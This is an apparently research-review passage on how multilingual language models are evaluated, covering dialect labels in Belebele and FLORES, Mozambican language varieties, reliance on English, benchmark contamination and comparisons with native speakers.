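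The standard also divides some languages much more finely than others. Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic each have their own code, while Xichangana shares one with South African Tsonga, and the Nyanja of Mozambique shares "nya" with the Chichewa of Malawi. One label may therefore cover a single dialect while another in the same format covers the national varieties of several countries.

### Arabic dialects and Latin-script Hindi in Belebele

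Bandarkar and colleagues deserve credit for listing 122 varieties instead of a shorter list of languages. Seven of the entries are Arabic. Two are Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in formal writing, in Arabic and Latin letters. The other five are regional: Egyptian, Moroccan, Mesopotamian (Iraq), Najdi (central Saudi Arabia) and North Levantine. A single "Arabic" score would have hidden these differences, shown here as percentages for three models that the team tested in 2023:

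| Variety, in Arabic script | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | InfoXLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard | 69.3 | 61.7 | 71.0 |
| Egyptian | 56.7 | 50.7 | 60.2 |
| North Levantine | 55.6 | 51.2 | 58.8 |
| Najdi | 55.1 | 50.2 | 59.9 |
| Mesopotamian | 51.6 | 47.9 | 57.3 |
| Moroccan | 45.7 | 40.6 | 48.7 |

GPT-3.5 averaged 52.9% in the five regional varieties, 16.4 points below its score in standard Arabic. The standard score alone greatly overstates how well it read Moroccan Arabic.

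Separate entries can also inflate a count of languages. GPT-3.5 scored at least 50% in 53 of the 122 varieties, but five of those were forms of Arabic and two were Chinese in different scripts. Counting Arabic and Chinese once each reduces the total to 48. The count looks even more arbitrary because GPT-3.5 passed the threshold for Hindi in Latin letters (52.3%) but just missed it in the usual Devanagari script (49.1%).

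The Latin-script versions are also more formal than what people usually write in Latin letters. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-focused models, people increasingly write the regional dialects in Latin letters, a practice known as Arabizi. Belebele's Latin-script Arabic is instead the formal standard language, which few people write that way, so GPT-3.5's 31.1% on it is weak evidence of how well the model reads Arabic text messages. Belebele's Latin-script Hindi is likewise converted from news reports and travel advice, while people who type Hindi this way are more often chatting.

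Even the basic facts attached to a label can be wrong. Belebele lists Tsonga and Nyanja as Afro-Asiatic, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew, but both are Bantu languages. The error doesn't change any individual language's score, but it would distort an average by language family.

### Labelling faults in FLORES

A language label is useful only if the text under it is in that variety. Abdulmumin and colleagues listed several complaints about wrong labels that users had posted on the FLORES developers' public issue trackers. These complaints are separate from the general translation errors that Taguchi and colleagues documented, since a fluent and accurate translation can still have the wrong label.

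| Reported fault | Is the variety in Belebele? |
|---|---|
| Mesopotamian, Najdi and Moroccan Arabic almost identical to standard Arabic | Yes, all three |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni Arabic (Yemen) almost identical to standard Arabic | No |
| Mandarin text filed as Cantonese | No |
| Variety and spelling system not given for Lombard and Sardinian | No |

Only the Arabic complaint directly affects Belebele, and the Belebele scores don't fit it well. If the Moroccan passages were nearly standard Arabic, models should have scored nearly as well on them as on the standard passages. But all three models in the earlier table scored more than 20 points lower on the Moroccan ones.

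One possible explanation is that the questions and answer options are closer to Moroccan Arabic than the passages are. Bandarkar and colleagues told the translators to use the same regional form as FLORES, but this was a new translation job several years later. Another is that the complaint is true of only some sentences. Counting the words that the Moroccan and Standard Arabic versions share, first in the passages and then in the questions, would help settle this.

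Near-identical text is not always a mistake. In *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had speakers translate exam questions into five dialects, then compared the vocabulary of each version with that of standard Arabic. Of the distinct words that appeared in either version, 70% appeared in both for Saudi Arabic and 41% for Moroccan. For example, the Saudi version of "Do traits change with age?" is the standard Arabic question without its opening question word.

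A good Najdi translation of an encyclopedia-style passage could therefore be close to standard Arabic, but this is much less plausible for Moroccan. The type of text probably made the problem worse, because Arabic speakers normally write news in the standard language, so someone translating a news report into Moroccan has few examples to follow.

It is also unclear how many of these faults remain. *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) repeats the complaint that the Moroccan text is essentially standard Arabic, but it cites the 2024 paper and reports no new check. FLORES+ now describes its Cantonese as the Hong Kong variety, but this clearer label does not establish that anyone replaced the Mandarin sentences.

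Corrections to FLORES+ would not automatically carry over to Belebele. Belebele's questions follow the wording of the FLORES passages, so anyone who rewrote the Moroccan passages would also have to check all 900 Moroccan questions.

### One translation, two references

The Mozambican study tests what happens when text in one national variety stands in for another. Ali and colleagues had native speakers translate all 2,009 public FLORES+ sentences into Xichangana and Mozambican Nyanja. They also added Sena, a language of about two million speakers that has its own language code but had no FLORES+ text. The translators worked from the Portuguese version instead of the English because Portuguese is the language of schooling in Mozambique and they knew it better.

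FLORES+ already had South African Tsonga and Malawian Chichewa versions of the same sentences, so the researchers could score one translation against two reference translations. In September 2026, they used Google Translate to translate the Portuguese sentences into Tsonga, since Google has no separate option for Xichangana. They then compared the same output with both the Tsonga and Xichangana references. They did the same for Chichewa and Mozambican Nyanja, and repeated the experiment with the open translation model NLLB.

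The scores below are in spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares short runs of word pieces instead of whole words. They cover the devtest half of FLORES+. For Nyanja, the researchers used only a subset of sentences they trusted.

| System | Tsonga reference | Xichangana reference | Chichewa reference | Mozambican Nyanja reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 22.42 | 7.11 | 18.47 | 12.37 |
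| NLLB | 18.91 | 5.81 | 15.59 | 12.56 |

Google's score was about 15.3 points, or 68%, lower against the Xichangana reference than against the Tsonga one. On the other half of the sentences, it was 18.9 points lower. The drop for Nyanja was smaller, at 6.1 points for Google and 3.0 for NLLB.

The output was the same each time, so the system's behaviour can't explain the drop. Ali and colleagues go further and write that "any score difference is attributable to the target variety alone". This is too strong, because the references differ in several other ways.

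Two good translators rarely produce the same sentence, even in the same variety. The study has only one translation into South African Tsonga, Google's target variety, so it can't show how far Google's score would have fallen against another. The Xichangana reference is also 22% shorter than the Tsonga one, and 40 of its sentences have fewer than half as many words as their Tsonga counterparts. Some of those translations may have left things out.

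The source language also affected the translations. One English sentence describes photons as smaller than "the stuff that makes up atoms", but the Portuguese version has "partículas" (particles) instead of "stuff". The Tsonga reference uses "swilo" (things), while the Xichangana uses "sviphemu" (pieces). The Chichewa and Mozambican Nyanja references differ in the same way, with "zinthu" (things) and "mbali" (parts). Each translator probably followed their source text, so this contrast may have little to do with how people speak on either side of the border.

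Spelling explains another part of the drop. Xichangana has "sv" where South African Tsonga has "sw", so "leswi" becomes "lesvi". The Xichangana text contains "sv" 3,681 times and "sw" 42 times, while the Tsonga text contains "sv" five times and "sw" 4,191 times. "sv" occurs about once every 11 words in the Xichangana text, often enough to interrupt a large share of the matching token sequences that spBLEU counts.

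A second measure, chrF++, counts matching letters as well as matching words, so small spelling differences should lower the score less. Google's chrF++ score fell from 47.89 to 36.03, or 25%. The two scales work differently, so the gap between 68% and 25% does not estimate the effect of spelling. Changing "sw" to "sv" throughout Google's output and scoring it again would be a simple way to estimate that effect.

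Real differences in vocabulary and grammar would probably remain. Mozambican Nyanja borrows from Portuguese as well as English. In one sentence about a village, for example, the Chichewa reference has "mudzi", while the Mozambican one has "muvila", from the Portuguese "vila". The references also differ in common grammatical words, such as "zomwe" and "zimene" (both meaning "which").

### Training a model on the Mozambican varieties

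Ali and colleagues then gave NLLB two new codes, tso_MZ_Latn and nya_MZ_Latn, and trained it further on text in all five varieties. Its score rose from 5.81 to 12.85 in Xichangana and from 12.56 to 17.89 in Mozambican Nyanja. It fell from 18.91 to 17.50 in South African Tsonga and from 14.70 to 11.06 in Chichewa.

The researchers interpret this pattern as the model learning to keep the varieties apart. That is plausible, but the training texts also differed in subject. The Chichewa and Tsonga texts came only from Jehovah's Witness publications. The Mozambican Nyanja texts were news stories, and the Xichangana texts included news, legal and religious material. FLORES+ contains news and no scripture, so training on news could have raised the Mozambican scores and training on religious texts could have lowered the others, regardless of variety.

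Naming the variety in a prompt worked less well than training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 received a description of each variety and wrote a separate translation for each. It scored 21.39 in Tsonga, almost as high as Google, but only 7.46 in Xichangana and 8.71 in Mozambican Nyanja.

These results don't measure comprehension, because a system that writes the wrong variety may still be able to read the right one. Google's output scored badly as Xichangana because it was Tsonga, but a reader who knows "leswi" can probably work out "lesvi". The study had no speakers judge the translations, so it doesn't show how many Mozambicans would find Google's Tsonga hard to follow.

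Some differences between varieties probably harm reading more than others. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (*Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, 2024) altered sentences in major languages to imitate related ones, and asked BLOOMZ, a small multilingual model, to translate them into English. When they respelled a Spanish sentence so that it began "Cualqeyer persona cue esté programendo un viajo", the translation did not change. But when they altered the small grammatical words in an Indonesian sentence, the translation turned a couple who could plan for their baby's adoption into a couple who "decided to adopt a baby".

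These are single examples from an old model, but they suggest that the switch from "sw" to "sv" could lower spBLEU by many points while causing few wrong answers to reading questions. Less frequent differences in grammar, however, might change an answer.

### Comprehension gaps between varieties

Direct evidence on comprehension comes mostly from Arabic. An early attempt to cover many languages was *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024), which collected existing datasets for ten tasks in 281 varieties. Its multiple-choice reading task is Belebele, so it adds no independent evidence about reading, and its models are now old. It does offer a way to compare gaps at different score levels:

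relative gap = (standard score − dialect score) / standard score

On Belebele, GPT-3.5 scored 69.3% in standard Arabic and 45.7% in Moroccan Arabic, a relative gap of 34% (23.6/69.3). This understates the loss, because guessing alone earns 25%. Bafna and colleagues subtract the guessing score from the standard Arabic score before dividing, which shows that GPT-3.5 lost 53% (23.6/44.3) of its above-chance score in Moroccan Arabic.

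Later Arabic tests covered other tasks, mainly by translating existing questions. *AraDiCE* (Mousi, Durrani and colleagues, 2024) used machine translations corrected by people. Correctors can leave standard Arabic words in place wherever they are understandable, which would make the dialect easier for a model. Altakrori and colleagues avoided this by having people translate 3,135 questions from scratch, on subjects such as law, anatomy and marketing, into Egyptian, Saudi, Emirati, Syrian and Moroccan Arabic. They compared these with standard Arabic and English versions.

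Across 19 open models with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, the average scores were:

| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 62.8 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 51.9 |
| Emirati | 49.8 |
| Egyptian | 48.9 |
| Saudi | 48.2 |
| Syrian | 46.6 |
| Moroccan | 45.0 |

All 19 models scored 1 to 5 points lower in the dialects than in standard Arabic. The average gap was 4.2 points overall and 6.9 for Moroccan, both smaller than the 10.9-point gap between English and standard Arabic. Reporting these models' standard Arabic scores as "Arabic" overstates their performance in the dialects, but less than reporting their English scores as general ability would.

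Jais 2, a larger model with about 70 billion parameters, scored 67.2% in the dialects and 70.7% in standard Arabic. The 3.5-point gap is 8% of its standard Arabic score after subtracting 25 points for guessing, compared with 16% for the average of the 19 smaller models. Dialect gaps may shrink as models improve, but one model is weak evidence.

These gaps may be larger in everyday Arabic, because the questions are technical and translators were told to keep standard Arabic terms where those were natural. A model that can answer a Moroccan question about international law might struggle with a Moroccan family's messages about a wedding. The questions also have no passages, so a model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know the law or the anatomy.

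The translators were native or near-native speakers, but when the team checked a sample, they found that some Emirati translations used Saudi words instead of Emirati ones. The team sent the Emirati and Syrian questions back for a second round of revision.

The study also tested whether models could tell standard Arabic and the five dialects apart. They identified standard Arabic 60% of the time but the dialects only 18% of the time, about what guessing would give. Naming the dialect in the prompt for the exam questions didn't help the models read it better, and lowered their scores by about two points on average.

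In a study of Mandarin, *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided translation by collecting 22,918 pairs of hotel reviews from Booking.com. Each pair had one review by a user from Taiwan and one by a user from mainland China, about the same hotel and with similar ratings and lengths. Six models read the reviews and guessed the rating on a scale of 1 to 10.

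When given each review as a single paragraph, GPT-4o guessed the exact rating for 25.0% of the mainland reviews and 22.2% of the Taiwanese ones. The gap was 5.0 percentage points for reviews of at least 50 characters. Guessing a rating requires less understanding than answering a detailed question. People in a small check also did better on the mainland reviews, so part of the gap may come from how reviewers in the two places express satisfaction. Belebele can't reliably test for a gap between mainland and Taiwanese Chinese because its two Chinese labels specify only simplified or traditional characters.

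Newer studies mostly measure translation and other tasks. Samil and Adelani (2026) extended FLORES+ to Sudanese Arabic and, according to Ali and colleagues, made the same argument about references for that dialect. *Jais 3* cites recent evaluations in which models still did worse in Arabic dialects than in Standard Arabic at cultural reasoning, translation and writing in a requested dialect. There appears to be no published reading test for Xichangana or Mozambican Nyanja.

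### The case for broad labels

Scarce data is one reason to keep labels broad. Ali and colleagues had only 8,164 training pairs between Portuguese and Mozambican Nyanja, compared with 56,902 for Chichewa. A developer who treated the two as unrelated languages would lose most of the useful text for Nyanja. This is a good reason to combine varieties in training but a weaker reason to combine them in testing, because a few hundred questions are enough to detect a large gap.

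It is also hard to decide where one variety ends and another begins. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) uses 978 sentences from 14 Arab countries to examine the common assumption that a dialect sentence is valid in only one region. The Saudi question about traits casts doubt on this assumption because its words are also good standard Arabic. A benchmark can't have a separate version for every town, and dividing by country would still leave a good deal of variation under each label, because dialects also differ between cities and social groups.

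A standard form may also be what a user needs. Arabic speakers read newspapers and official documents in Modern Standard Arabic wherever they live, so a test in it is more relevant than one in Moroccan Arabic for a tool that summarises government reports. The argument is weaker for Xichangana, because schools in Mozambique teach in Portuguese. Most Xichangana speakers have had no reason to learn the South African standard, so a high score in that standard is less useful to them.

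### Better labels and separate scores

More detailed labels are the easiest remedy. Faisal and colleagues identify each variety with a finer code from a catalogue of the world's languages and dialects. Where that isn't enough, they add the area, the register, the spelling system and whether the language is written or spoken. The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI, 2025), which maintains FLORES+, asks contributors to name the variety they used and describe variation in dialect and spelling. This takes only a few sentences of documentation, and would have been enough to inform readers that tso_Latn contains South African Tsonga.

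Detailed labels can't help a Xichangana speaker until there is Xichangana text to label. In *Expanding the FLORES+ Multilingual Benchmark*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2024) kept the cost down by adapting the existing Catalan text to Valencian instead of translating it again. El Mekki and colleagues recruited 55 people from 13 Arab countries to translate conversations into their own dialects, and recorded each contributor's city. Researchers could use this data to test whether a model handles one city's Arabic better than another's, although a language model wrote the original English conversations.

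Ali and colleagues recommend reporting each variety's score separately. Developers who run Belebele can already do this for Arabic by printing all the scores instead of an average.

They could also start testing comprehension in Xichangana with little extra work, because the Mozambican team has already translated the FLORES sentences that make up Belebele's passages. A full version would need translations of the 900 questions and their answer options, roughly 27,000 words in English. As a first step, testers could keep the questions in English, as Bandarkar and colleagues suggested for FLORES languages that Belebele leaves out. Giving a model the same English questions with the Tsonga and then the Xichangana passages would show how much the difference in variety lowers its reading score.

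## Answering through English and prior exposure to the texts

A model can answer a translated question without having learned much about how people use the language. If it can work out the English meaning of a Belebele passage in Zulu, it can use what it learned from English text to connect the sentences, compare the four options and supply relevant facts. Belebele's passages were originally in English, so the model would be recovering roughly the text that the annotators read when they wrote the questions.

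There is some evidence that models work through English internally. Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, to translate words between two other languages. When they decoded the model's intermediate steps, they often found the English word.

The same paper also compares whole sentences, measuring "alignment", or how similar a model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation are. Across 44 languages, models did better on Belebele in languages that aligned more closely with English, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.97. These correlations are inflated, because each is the best result from up to 27 ways of measuring alignment. Languages that aligned well with English also tended to align well with other languages, so the models may use a shared representation that isn't especially English. The translation results point more specifically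 to English, because when a model translated between two languages, their alignment with English predicted the quality at least as well as their alignment with each other.

### What English loses

Working through English can still count as understanding. Someone who learned Portuguese as an adult may translate a railway notice in her head and know when the train leaves. A model can likewise understand a passage about insects folding their wings through English, because nothing in the passage depends on the language it is written in.

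Answering through English fails when the English version leaves something out. In Portuguese, someone who "swallows frogs" at work puts up with unpleasant treatment without complaining, but a literal translation loses that meaning. In French, a stranger who switches from "vous" to "tu" may cause offence, but English uses "you" for both. A model that kept only the English could not explain why the other person was offended.

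In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that translates a question into English, reasons in English and translates the answer back. One of their examples with local meanings is a Malay question about what Malays usually eat first when they break their fast in Ramadan. The system correctly answered "Dates" in English, but the final step received only that word and translated it as "tarikh", a calendar date. When the final step also received the original question, it produced "kurma", the fruit.

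A Chinese question was about "tangren", figures that street vendors make from hot syrup. The translation used "candy figurines", and the model concluded that clay figures break more easily than tangren, when the reverse is true.

Mazumder and colleagues then compared this system with one whose final step was given the original question, its translation and the English reasoning. A language model compared 300 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. It rated the version with more context better in 36% of cases, the standard version better in 16%, and the rest as ties. Some of the gain may come from correcting mistakes, because the final step could revise the answer as well as translate it.

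A model that uses English only in its internal processing should lose less meaning than a system that first translates the text into English, since the original words remain in its input. But Belebele can't measure how much it loses, because the test's Zulu sentences were all translated from English and so contain few Zulu idioms or local meanings to miss.

### Belebele translated back into English

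In 2023, Bandarkar and colleagues tested how much answering through English helps. They used software to translate Belebele's passages, questions and answers from 91 languages back into English, and gave the translations to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Its average score rose from 44.1% in the original 91 languages to 57.1% in English, or from 25% to 43% after correction for guessing.

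The model scored at least 50% in 71 of the 91 languages after translation, but in only 32 without it. Translation helped in 68 languages, none of them high-resource. The model scored clearly better without translation only in German and Italian.

The 13-point gain mainly reflects how much better the translation software handled these languages than Llama 2 did. It also shows that a system can average 57.1% on Belebele when the model answering the questions is given no text in the language being tested. Llama 2 scored 78.8% on the English originals, and translation errors probably explain most of the gap, because the model was given English both times.

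Mazumder and colleagues ran a newer version of this comparison in 121 languages. Each model had to do its own translation, so the English route could no longer borrow another system's knowledge of the language. These are the average scores, as percentages:

| Model | Answering directly | Answering through English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 56.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.7 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 53.5 |

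Translating the items into English before answering raised Llama's score slightly and lowered the other two models' scores sharply. The translation step itself seems to have lost information, so these results are weak evidence that newer models no longer benefit from English. Even when the items were already in English, "translating" them lowered Llama's score from 90% to 80% and Mistral's from 67% to 57%. Each of these drops amounts to only three questions, because scores in individual languages move in steps of 3.3 points, which implies 30 questions per language.

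An automated check of translations from all ten benchmarks in the study supports this. It rated only 65% of GPT-4o-mini's translations as faithful, 40% of Llama's and 27% of Mistral's. About a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's translations had structural faults, such as a missing question or repeated options. The translation prompt also mentioned a question and its options but no passage, so a model may sometimes have left the passage out. Repeating the 2023 experiment with a current model and a good separate translator would provide better evidence.

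### Translation quality as a proxy

If models answer by recovering the English meaning, their translation scores should predict their scores on other tests. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, tested this prediction on 14 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They scored each model's translations from English into many languages, then checked whether the languages with better translations also had higher scores on nine benchmarks.

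The correlations were strong for Microsoft's Phi-4, the paper's main example, with medians of 0.87, 0.89 and 0.91 for the three translation measures that use neural networks to judge quality. On Belebele, one of these three measures had a correlation of 0.94 with Phi-4's accuracy across 115 languages. The relationship also held across the full set of models.

The relationship was weaker on some other tests. The median correlation across all the translation measures was 0.83 for Belebele, but 0.72 for mathematics (MGSM) and 0.62 for local exam questions (INCLUDE). Some of the correlations are based on very few languages, in one case only three.

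Issaka and colleagues take the results as evidence that translation and other language tasks draw on much the same abilities. Translating a sentence well requires working out what it means, and translation datasets already cover about 200 languages. They therefore recommend translation as an easy first check, followed by other tests where needed. This is reasonable, especially for languages that have no other test.

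A more sceptical interpretation is that Belebele and similar benchmarks mostly test whether a model can translate into English. The study can't confirm this because it scored translation from English, and writing good Zulu from an English sentence is a different skill from working out what a Zulu sentence means in English.

As with the correlation between Belebele and XNLI, a simpler explanation is that a model trained on more text in a language would probably do better on both tests, even if the two skills had little in common. Issaka and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause.

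Results for individual questions would help more. Testers could have a model translate each Belebele passage into English, ask bilingual readers to mark the mistakes, and see whether the model fails the questions that depend on the mistranslated parts. If nearly all its wrong answers were on those questions, the sceptical interpretation would look much stronger.

Even without that experiment, the correlation means that a good Belebele score provides less additional evidence when a developer also reports a good FLORES score, since one largely predicts the other. The two tests share their sentences, but this is probably not the main reason for the correlation, because Phi-4's Belebele scores had a similar correlation with its translation scores on NTREX, a separate collection of news texts.

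### Exposure to the test texts

A model may also have seen the texts before the test. FLORES and Belebele are free to download, and the English articles behind them are on the public web. A model's training data could therefore include those articles, the FLORES translations, or the Belebele questions with their answers. Having the questions and answers would distort scores the most, but even the English article could help a model that can match a Zulu passage to it by names and numbers.

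Translation can also hide a model's exposure to a benchmark. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes cross-lingual contamination, in which a model trains on a translated copy of a benchmark. A developer who searches the training data for the English questions will not find the translated copy.

Bandarkar and colleagues knew that Belebele might end up in future training data if they published it, but judged open access worth the risk. The developers of BLOOMZ had already trained it to translate sentences from FLORES, the source of Belebele's passages, so Bandarkar and colleagues reported its score but left it out of their analysis. BLOOMZ averaged 43.2% on Belebele, below GPT-3.5's 51.1%, so having the passages in its training data did not guarantee a high score. Bandarkar and colleagues also warned that they could not check whether GPT-3.5 had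 trained on FLORES.

The effect on BLOOMZ's translation scores was much larger. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested its 7-billion-parameter version on FLORES, with Llama 3.1 8B as a comparison. BLOOMZ often scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into languages such as English, Tamil and Vietnamese, far above what a model of its size should manage. It scored close to zero on other texts in Tamil, Malayalam and Odia, because it had memorised the FLORES sentences and could hardly translate into these languages.

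BLOOMZ was not trained on Ewe or Maori, yet it scored over 10 BLEU when translating from them into a few languages, outscoring Llama. It probably recognised something in the sentence and reproduced a translation it had memorised. Rewording the input did not prevent this, as BLOOMZ still scored 62 BLEU when translating paraphrased Vietnamese sentences into Tamil.

Names may be one of the cues that trigger a model's recall of a memorised translation. Replacing all the names in a sentence lowered BLOOMZ's scores by 10 to 20 points. But Llama's scores also fell by about 10 points, because a translation with different names can't fully match the original reference. Memorisation therefore explains only part of BLOOMZ's drop.

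Tan and colleagues also contaminated Llama on purpose by training it on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. Its scores on BLEU, the standard measure, then rose by up to 16 points for most language pairs it had not been trained on, such as German to Japanese. A second measure, which compares meaning instead of exact wording, fell for nearly all pairs, so the translations had mostly got worse.

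These experiments show that exposure in some languages can raise translation scores in others, but not how much it would raise reading scores. Each Belebele question is multiple-choice with four options, so a model that had memorised a Tamil sentence would still have to recall what the passage said and apply it to the question.

### Conflicting results for FLORES

Researchers disagree about how many models have memorised FLORES. Earlier work flagged all seven models it tested, but Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs of contamination in only 1.2% of the model-language pairs they audited.

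The seven come from *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024), which used a test based on the order of the items. A model trained on a copy of the dataset may assign the items a higher probability in their published order than in a random one. Ahuja and colleagues divided the items into 48 blocks and compared the original order of each block with 768 shuffled versions. They pooled items from all the languages, so a positive result doesn't show which languages the model had seen. The test never compares the benchmark with training data, although Uppadhyay and colleagues describe it as a test for overlapping text.

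This method works only if the order would make no difference to a model that had never seen the dataset. FLORES is a poor fit because neighbouring sentences often come from the same article, which is why Belebele's developers could build passages from it. A sentence about a plane crash makes the next sentence about its pilot easier to predict. Unless the sampling separated such sentences, a model with no exposure to FLORES could also assign a higher probability to the published order, and some or all of the seven positive results could be false.

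Uppadhyay and colleagues instead used a paraphrase test called STAMP. A large language model wrote nine paraphrases of each item, and the researchers checked whether the tested models did better on the original, as they should if they had memorised its exact wording. They ran the test separately for each language and flagged a result when its p-value was below 0.05.

The test flagged 15 of 1,252 combinations. At that threshold, it should have flagged about 63 by chance even if no model had seen FLORES, which suggests that it was too cautious on this dataset. One possible reason is that machine-written text tends to be more predictable to models than human writing. The paraphrases would then have an advantage that could hide some memorisation of the originals.

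Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both studies tested. The order test flagged it, but the paraphrase test flagged it in only 3 of 204 languages. Tan and colleagues found so little sign of memorisation that they used its instruction-tuned version as their uncontaminated comparison. Llama may have seen FLORES in training and retained little of it. In that case, the order test would have correctly detected exposure that, as the paraphrase test indicates, hardly affected the scores.

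The paraphrase test did find contamination in other datasets. It flagged 67.9% of combinations for PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 45.5% for MGSM, but only 1.0% for the newer INCLUDE. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that older and better-known datasets are more at risk. FLORES is both, so either its low figure is an exception or the test missed contamination.

### Why low-resource languages are harder to check

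Models may be more likely to have already seen a benchmark's texts in languages with little text. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian speech recognition, notes that such languages depend on a few texts that developers reuse widely. The study therefore introduces a new test built from unpublished text.

Detection is also less reliable in these languages, because the tests depend on how well another model can paraphrase text in them. If that model writes poor Wolof, its paraphrases may differ from the original in quality or meaning, which makes the comparison noisy. STAMP also marks its paraphrases with a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens, and this pattern is weaker when a tokenizer breaks words into many small pieces.

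Uppadhyay and colleagues had similar trouble with a second method, a quiz in which a model must distinguish the original item from four slightly reworded copies. GPT-4.1 wrote the copies, changing an average of 48.1% of the text in English questions from one knowledge test but only 5.8% in Amharic mathematics questions. When the copies are nearly identical to the original, even a model that has memorised it may do no better than guessing.

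Models recognised the English originals in one set of mathematics questions 45.7% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the versions in African languages. The gap could mean that fewer of the African versions were in the models' training data, but weaker quiz questions could also produce it. Changing the dataset name in the prompt from AfriMGSM to MGSM changed one model's recognition rate by 23 points, even though the English questions were identical.

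### Contamination of Belebele itself

No published study appears to have measured contamination of Belebele. It was not among the seven datasets that Ahuja and colleagues tested, and neither of the audit's two contamination checks included it. Results for FLORES are only indirect evidence, because a model could have trained on the passages without the questions, or on a later copy of Belebele that includes the answers.

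A fairly simple, direct test would be to change the fact in each passage that determines the answer, so that another of the four options becomes correct. The passage about insects, for example, could say that folding the wings increases flight speed instead of hiding places. A model that relies on memory instead of reading the passage would tend to give the old answer. General knowledge could also lead a model to the old answer, so testers would need to make the same kind of change to passages that no model has seen, for comparison. Native speakers would have to make the edits in each language, but a sample of 100 questions would be enough to reveal a large effect.

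## The distance from native-level understanding

Even if a model had never trained on Belebele's texts and scored as high in Zulu as in English, its score would show only that it can find facts in short, formal Zulu passages and draw simple inferences from them. Zulu speakers do much more when they read a letter from a relative or follow an argument on the radio.

Native-level understanding is how well adults who grew up with a language, and still use it, understand ordinary writing and speech. Much of it concerns things nobody states outright. A neighbour who writes "Your party sounded fun last night" may be complaining about the noise. In Javanese, the verb for eating is "mangan" for a friend but "dhahar" for a respected elder, so using "mangan" for someone's grandmother would sound rude. The mixed Hindi-English message "Kal ki meeting cancel ho gayi" means that a meeting is off. Since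 "kal" can mean yesterday or tomorrow, the reader has to know which meeting the sender has in mind.

Belebele and AfriQA touch few of these abilities:

| Ability | Belebele | AfriQA |
|---|---|---|
| Working out implied meaning | Simple inferences within a passage | No |
| Judging politeness and register | No | No |
| Understanding idioms | Rarely | No |
| Recognising humour and irony | No | No |
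| Reading mixed-language text | No | Only odd words, such as "stadium" in a Bemba question |
| Recognising local references | Rarely | In some questions |
| Following speech | Only in a separate spoken version | No |

Even for the abilities a test covers, most scores can't show that a model is "near human", because nobody has tested people on the same items. Belebele has a human baseline, but it comes from four of its authors answering in English.

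Even a test written by native speakers may not report how well people score on it. In *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers built a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties. They aimed for questions that an average native speaker could answer, but the main results include no human score. On the translated part of the test, where guessing would earn 25%, the best model scored 33% in Ekpeye and 37% in Idoma, two Nigerian languages. Those scores are surely far below a native speaker's. A score of 92% in Lingala is harder to interpret, because we don't know what Lingala speakers would get.

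The best Lingala score fell to 72% on the questions written by Lingala speakers, many of which are about local food and customs. These questions have only two options, so the drop is larger after correction for guessing, from 89% to 44%. The models may know too little about life where people speak Lingala, or those 100 questions may be harder. Testing Lingala speakers on both sets of questions would help to tell which.

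### People and models on the same questions

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) recruited 480 people online, 40 for each of 12 languages, for *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, the largest recent comparison of models with native speakers. A typical item was the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", followed by a question about whether Mary had deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the English items into their native languages. People and models saw each item three times, in random order, and gave one-word answers.

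People answered an average of 94% to 98% of the yes-or-no questions correctly in every language. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 59% in Japanese to 94% in Spanish, with 82% in English. After correction for guessing, people scored 96% in Japanese and GPT-4o scored 18%. People had a clear advantage in 34 of the 36 model-language pairs. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian.

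The steady human scores suggest that translation did not make the questions much harder in any language, so it probably doesn't explain the models' uneven results. Belebele has no such check. However, all 12 languages in this test have plenty of digital text, and the three models are old. Newer models that reason before answering would probably do better on this kind of puzzle.

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi et al., 2026) includes several languages with less available text. Native speakers collected idioms in 18 languages and dialects and wrote sentences that used each one figuratively and, where possible, literally. In English, for example, "kicked the bucket" usually means "died", but it can also describe a cow kicking an actual bucket. A model or person then had to choose the right meaning from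 four options.

For nine of the languages, native speakers answered questions on a random 10% of the idioms. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Language | Native speakers | Best closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 96 | 89 | 23 |
| Minangkabau | 96 | 82 | 63 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 92 | 83 | 75 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 89 | 62 | 65 |
| Russian | 99 | 65 | 86 |
| Vietnamese | 100 | 100 | 100 |

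Across all nine, people averaged 94%, the best closed models 81% and the best open models 72%. The samples are small. Ten per cent of the Yoruba material is about 27 questions, so the closed model's 7-point gap there amounts to two questions. The Moroccan gap is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

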